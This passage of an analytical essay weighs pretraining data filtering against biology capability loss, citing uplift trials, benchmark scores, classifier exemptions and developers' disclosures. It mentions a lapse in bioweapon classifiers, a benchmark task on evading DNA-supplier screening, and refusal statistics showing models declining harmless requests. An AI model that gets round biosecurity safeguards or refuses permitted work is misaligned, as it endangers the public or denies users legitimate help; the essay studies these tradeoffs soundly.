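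But the premise about tools is in tension with the premise about lost capability. If a model can look up everything that a broad filter removed, it can look up immunology too, and biologists lose little. If looking things up is a poor substitute for knowing them, biologists lose more, but so do attackers. Wei could reply that a determined attacker will put up with a slow and unreliable assistant, while a scientist will switch to another product. That may be right, but it is a claim about users that a benchmark can only partly test.

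A stronger version of the objection is that filtering is redundant. A developer whose model can search the web needs a safeguard to stop it from using dangerous material it finds, and that safeguard would also stop it from repeating dangerous material it remembers. This argument assumes that the safeguard never fails. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed an eleven-month gap in the company's bioweapon classifiers. A pretraining filter can't be left switched off by mistake, so it could have provided some protection during that time.

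### How both accounts could be right

The two sides studied very different models. The unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model got 45% on MMLU. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% on a virology test where human experts averaged 22.1%. A model that strong may be able to reconstruct much of what a narrow filter removes. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but they measured effectiveness relative to unfiltered models, and only up to 1.8 billion parameters. Anthropic has to worry about how much help its model can give, however far it falls behind an unfiltered one.

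The tests differ as well. O'Brien and colleagues used questions with fixed answers. Anthropic's evidence includes a controlled trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and experts graded the plans:

| Help available | Average score | Score relative to internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Internet alone | 25% | 1.00 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
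| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic's threshold for stronger safeguards was 2.8 times the internet-only score, or about 70%. Opus 4 scored below it, but within the margin of error, and every plan still contained critical failures. A filter for Opus 4 would have needed to lower the score enough to rule out 70% with some confidence. Lowering the model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio might or might not do that.

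Models can rank differently on knowledge and practical ability. Beam scored highest of the 13 models on pathogen knowledge, but it came eleventh on a task that required an agent to divide a DNA sequence into fragments suitable for ordering and reassembly. It also came eleventh on a task about evading the screening that DNA suppliers use. These tasks had only ten target sequences each, so the exact ranks are uncertain.

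The value of a filter also depends on the other safeguards. Suppose a company's classifiers stop 99% of misuse attempts, and a filter would make half of all attempts fail, including half of those that get past the classifiers. The filter then prevents only an additional 0.5% of attempts. If the developer publishes the weights, users can run the model without any classifiers, and the same filter prevents 50%. The filter reduces capability equally in both cases, but it prevents a hundred times as many of the attempts when the weights are public.

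This probably overstates the benefit for open weights, because attackers can retrain the model or give it the missing papers. O'Brien now writes that filtering alone is "insufficient for open-weight safety" and that *Deep Ignorance* may have been too optimistic about it. He worries that companies will treat filtering as a complete solution, when the harder task is to prevent a model from learning the knowledge later or reasoning about it in context.

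Other open models also reduce the benefit of filtering. All 13 models in the Beam comparison beat the human-expert reference on the pathogen test, scoring between 48.3% and 61%. If one developer filtered its next model, an attacker could download a rival's instead. The developer would take the full loss in capability, while the public would gain little until most of the leading open models had similar filters. Reflection AI judges its own releases by the risk they add to what is already available, a standard that gives developers little incentive to filter first.

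Finally, people who agree on all the measurements can still disagree about the value of biology research. Wei says it isn't clear that the reduction in weapons risk would outweigh the loss to beneficial work. Someone who thinks an engineered pandemic is much more likely, or who expects less from AI in medicine, could choose the strict filter based on the same frontier.

### Who bears the cost

An average over all users can make even a severe loss look negligible, because few people ask a chatbot about immunology. The following figures are invented:

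| Group | Share of users | Capability cost on their own questions | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists in infectious disease and immunology | 0.1% | 30 points | 0.03 points |
| Other life scientists and biology students | 1% | 2 points | 0.02 points |
| Everyone else | 98.9% | 0 points | 0 points |
| All users | 100% | | 0.05 points |

The specialists lose 600 times as much as the average user. A developer could truthfully report an average loss of 0.05 points for a model that had become nearly useless to the specialists.

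Weighting the groups by number of users may also understate what is at stake, because a scientist's work can benefit many people who never use the model. Anthropic gives the examples of two life-science customers. Benchling uses Claude to help researchers structure data and generate insights, and Biomni uses it to speed up bioinformatics and automate experimental design. An average over accounts might count each company once, even if many laboratories depend on it.

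The safety gain is spread widely, since a pandemic would harm people who had never heard of the model. Rejecting a filter only because it makes the model less useful to a small group would therefore be a mistake. But the developer should know how much that group loses, and may be able to compensate its members by giving them a different model.

### A general model and a specialist model

O'Brien's reply to Wei proposes that a developer pretrain on filtered data and then make two versions of the model. The general version would go to more than 99% of users and might know biology up to about the first year of a doctorate. The developer would train the specialist version further on the filtered-out text and offer it only to people who register in advance, such as biologists.

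A frontier for single models shows this as two points, one with low hazard and low adjacent capability and the other with high values on both. Neither point describes the service as a whole. Suppose that the general version scores 40% on an immunology test and the specialist version 60%, and that 90% of the biologists who need the specialist version get it. Their average is then

0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58%

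Almost all the public, including almost all would-be attackers, still has the general version. If the company had assigned the two versions at random, it would have needed to give 90% of people the specialist version to reach the same average. Vetting can therefore achieve a combination of safety and usefulness well beyond the straight line between the two models. The size of this gain depends on how often vetting admits an attacker or rejects a genuine scientist, and tests of the models don't measure either error rate. The arrangement also fails completely if someone steals or publishes the specialist version.

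Anthropic already runs something similar without a second model. According to its *Risk Report*, it lets vetted users bypass the classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. One large life-sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions. People with US security clearances can use a separate government product, and a few hundred other users have exemptions. These arrangements suggest that, under a two-model scheme, scientists at a large company would probably get the specialist model, while students, independent researchers and small laboratories might find it harder to qualify and be left with the filtered one.

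Exemptions are also much easier to grant when the safeguard is a classifier, because the developer only has to switch it off for that user. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" and says that training separate frontier models for different users would be prohibitively expensive. Its experimental alternative, the removable modules that Roland and colleagues tested, would produce 16 versions of a model from one training run if there were four sensitive subjects. Anthropic hasn't used the method in any Claude model, and concedes that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

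O'Brien's scheme should take less compute than two full training runs, because the two versions share most of their training. But filtering is attractive for open-weight models partly because filtered models are slow to relearn what was removed, and the developer would face the same difficulty in making the specialist version. The developer has far more text and compute than most attackers, so it could probably succeed, but a benchmark should compare the specialist version with a matched unfiltered model before anyone assumes that biologists lose nothing.

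### What developers disclose

Developers could settle some of this dispute by publishing hazard scores for their own filters and how much those filters reduce capabilities, but few do. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues complained that companies that reported filtering pretraining data did not disclose their method, the amount of data removed or any measured effect on capabilities.

According to the model card for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. The quoted statement gives no capability comparison and doesn't specify how much biology the filters removed from the corpus.

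Anthropic discloses much more about its other safeguards than about filtering. Its February 2026 *Risk Report* lists classifiers, access controls, a bug bounty, threat intelligence and security for the model weights. The list doesn't include a pretraining filter, although Anthropic withheld one item for public safety. The report's biology results draw on Anthropic's system cards for individual models. They compare Claude models with one another, not with versions trained on differently filtered data.

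Meta credits pretraining filtering, along with later training and system-level guardrails, for its Muse Spark model's refusals on biological and chemical weapons. In its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, however, Meta judged that the model's chemical and biological capabilities probably reached the company's "high risk" category before safeguards. If the tested model had been trained on filtered data, then filtering alone was not enough to keep it out of that category, roughly as Wei would predict.

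The November 2026 Beam report lists pretraining data filtering as part of the model's safety work, but it does not describe a biosecurity filter. Reflection AI removed duplicates, sexual and other unsuitable content, and personal data, and says that future filtering will target individual harms. Beam's high score on pathogens is therefore not evidence that biosecurity filtering fails. The report also gives no capability comparison for the filter it describes. Inkling, a Thinking Machines Lab model, came second in the report's virology comparison. The company's *Training Data Documentation* similarly mentions removing duplicates and low-quality data but no filter for hazards.

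Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has made the most specific recent claim, but it concerns hacking, not biology. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training while retaining general coding skills. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the company's account of the reduced hacking ability unusually frank for a product launch, but O'Brien thinks the results on its private benchmarks look weak.

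The coding scores don't show how much removing the cyber data reduced the model's capability. On one of Moonshot AI's own tests, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2%, compared with 55.95% for the earlier K3. But Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that the new model is K3 with substantially more post-training, so the extra training could have hidden a loss. Starting from K3 also means that the base model may have learned about hacking before Moonshot removed anything. A fair comparison would need a version of K3.1 Pro with the same post-training and the cyber data left in.

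For refusals, by contrast, Reflection AI reports how each stage changed both the model's refusals of harmful requests and its answers to harmless ones. Reinforcement learning raised the safety-trained model's refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% and lowered its answers to harmless ones by 10.5%. The next stage reversed much of this, lowering refusals by 4.4% and raising answers to harmless requests by 9.9%. Measuring a pretraining filter this way takes a second pretraining run, which few companies would pay for at full size. They could still publish the two figures for a pair of smaller models, as Chen and colleagues did.
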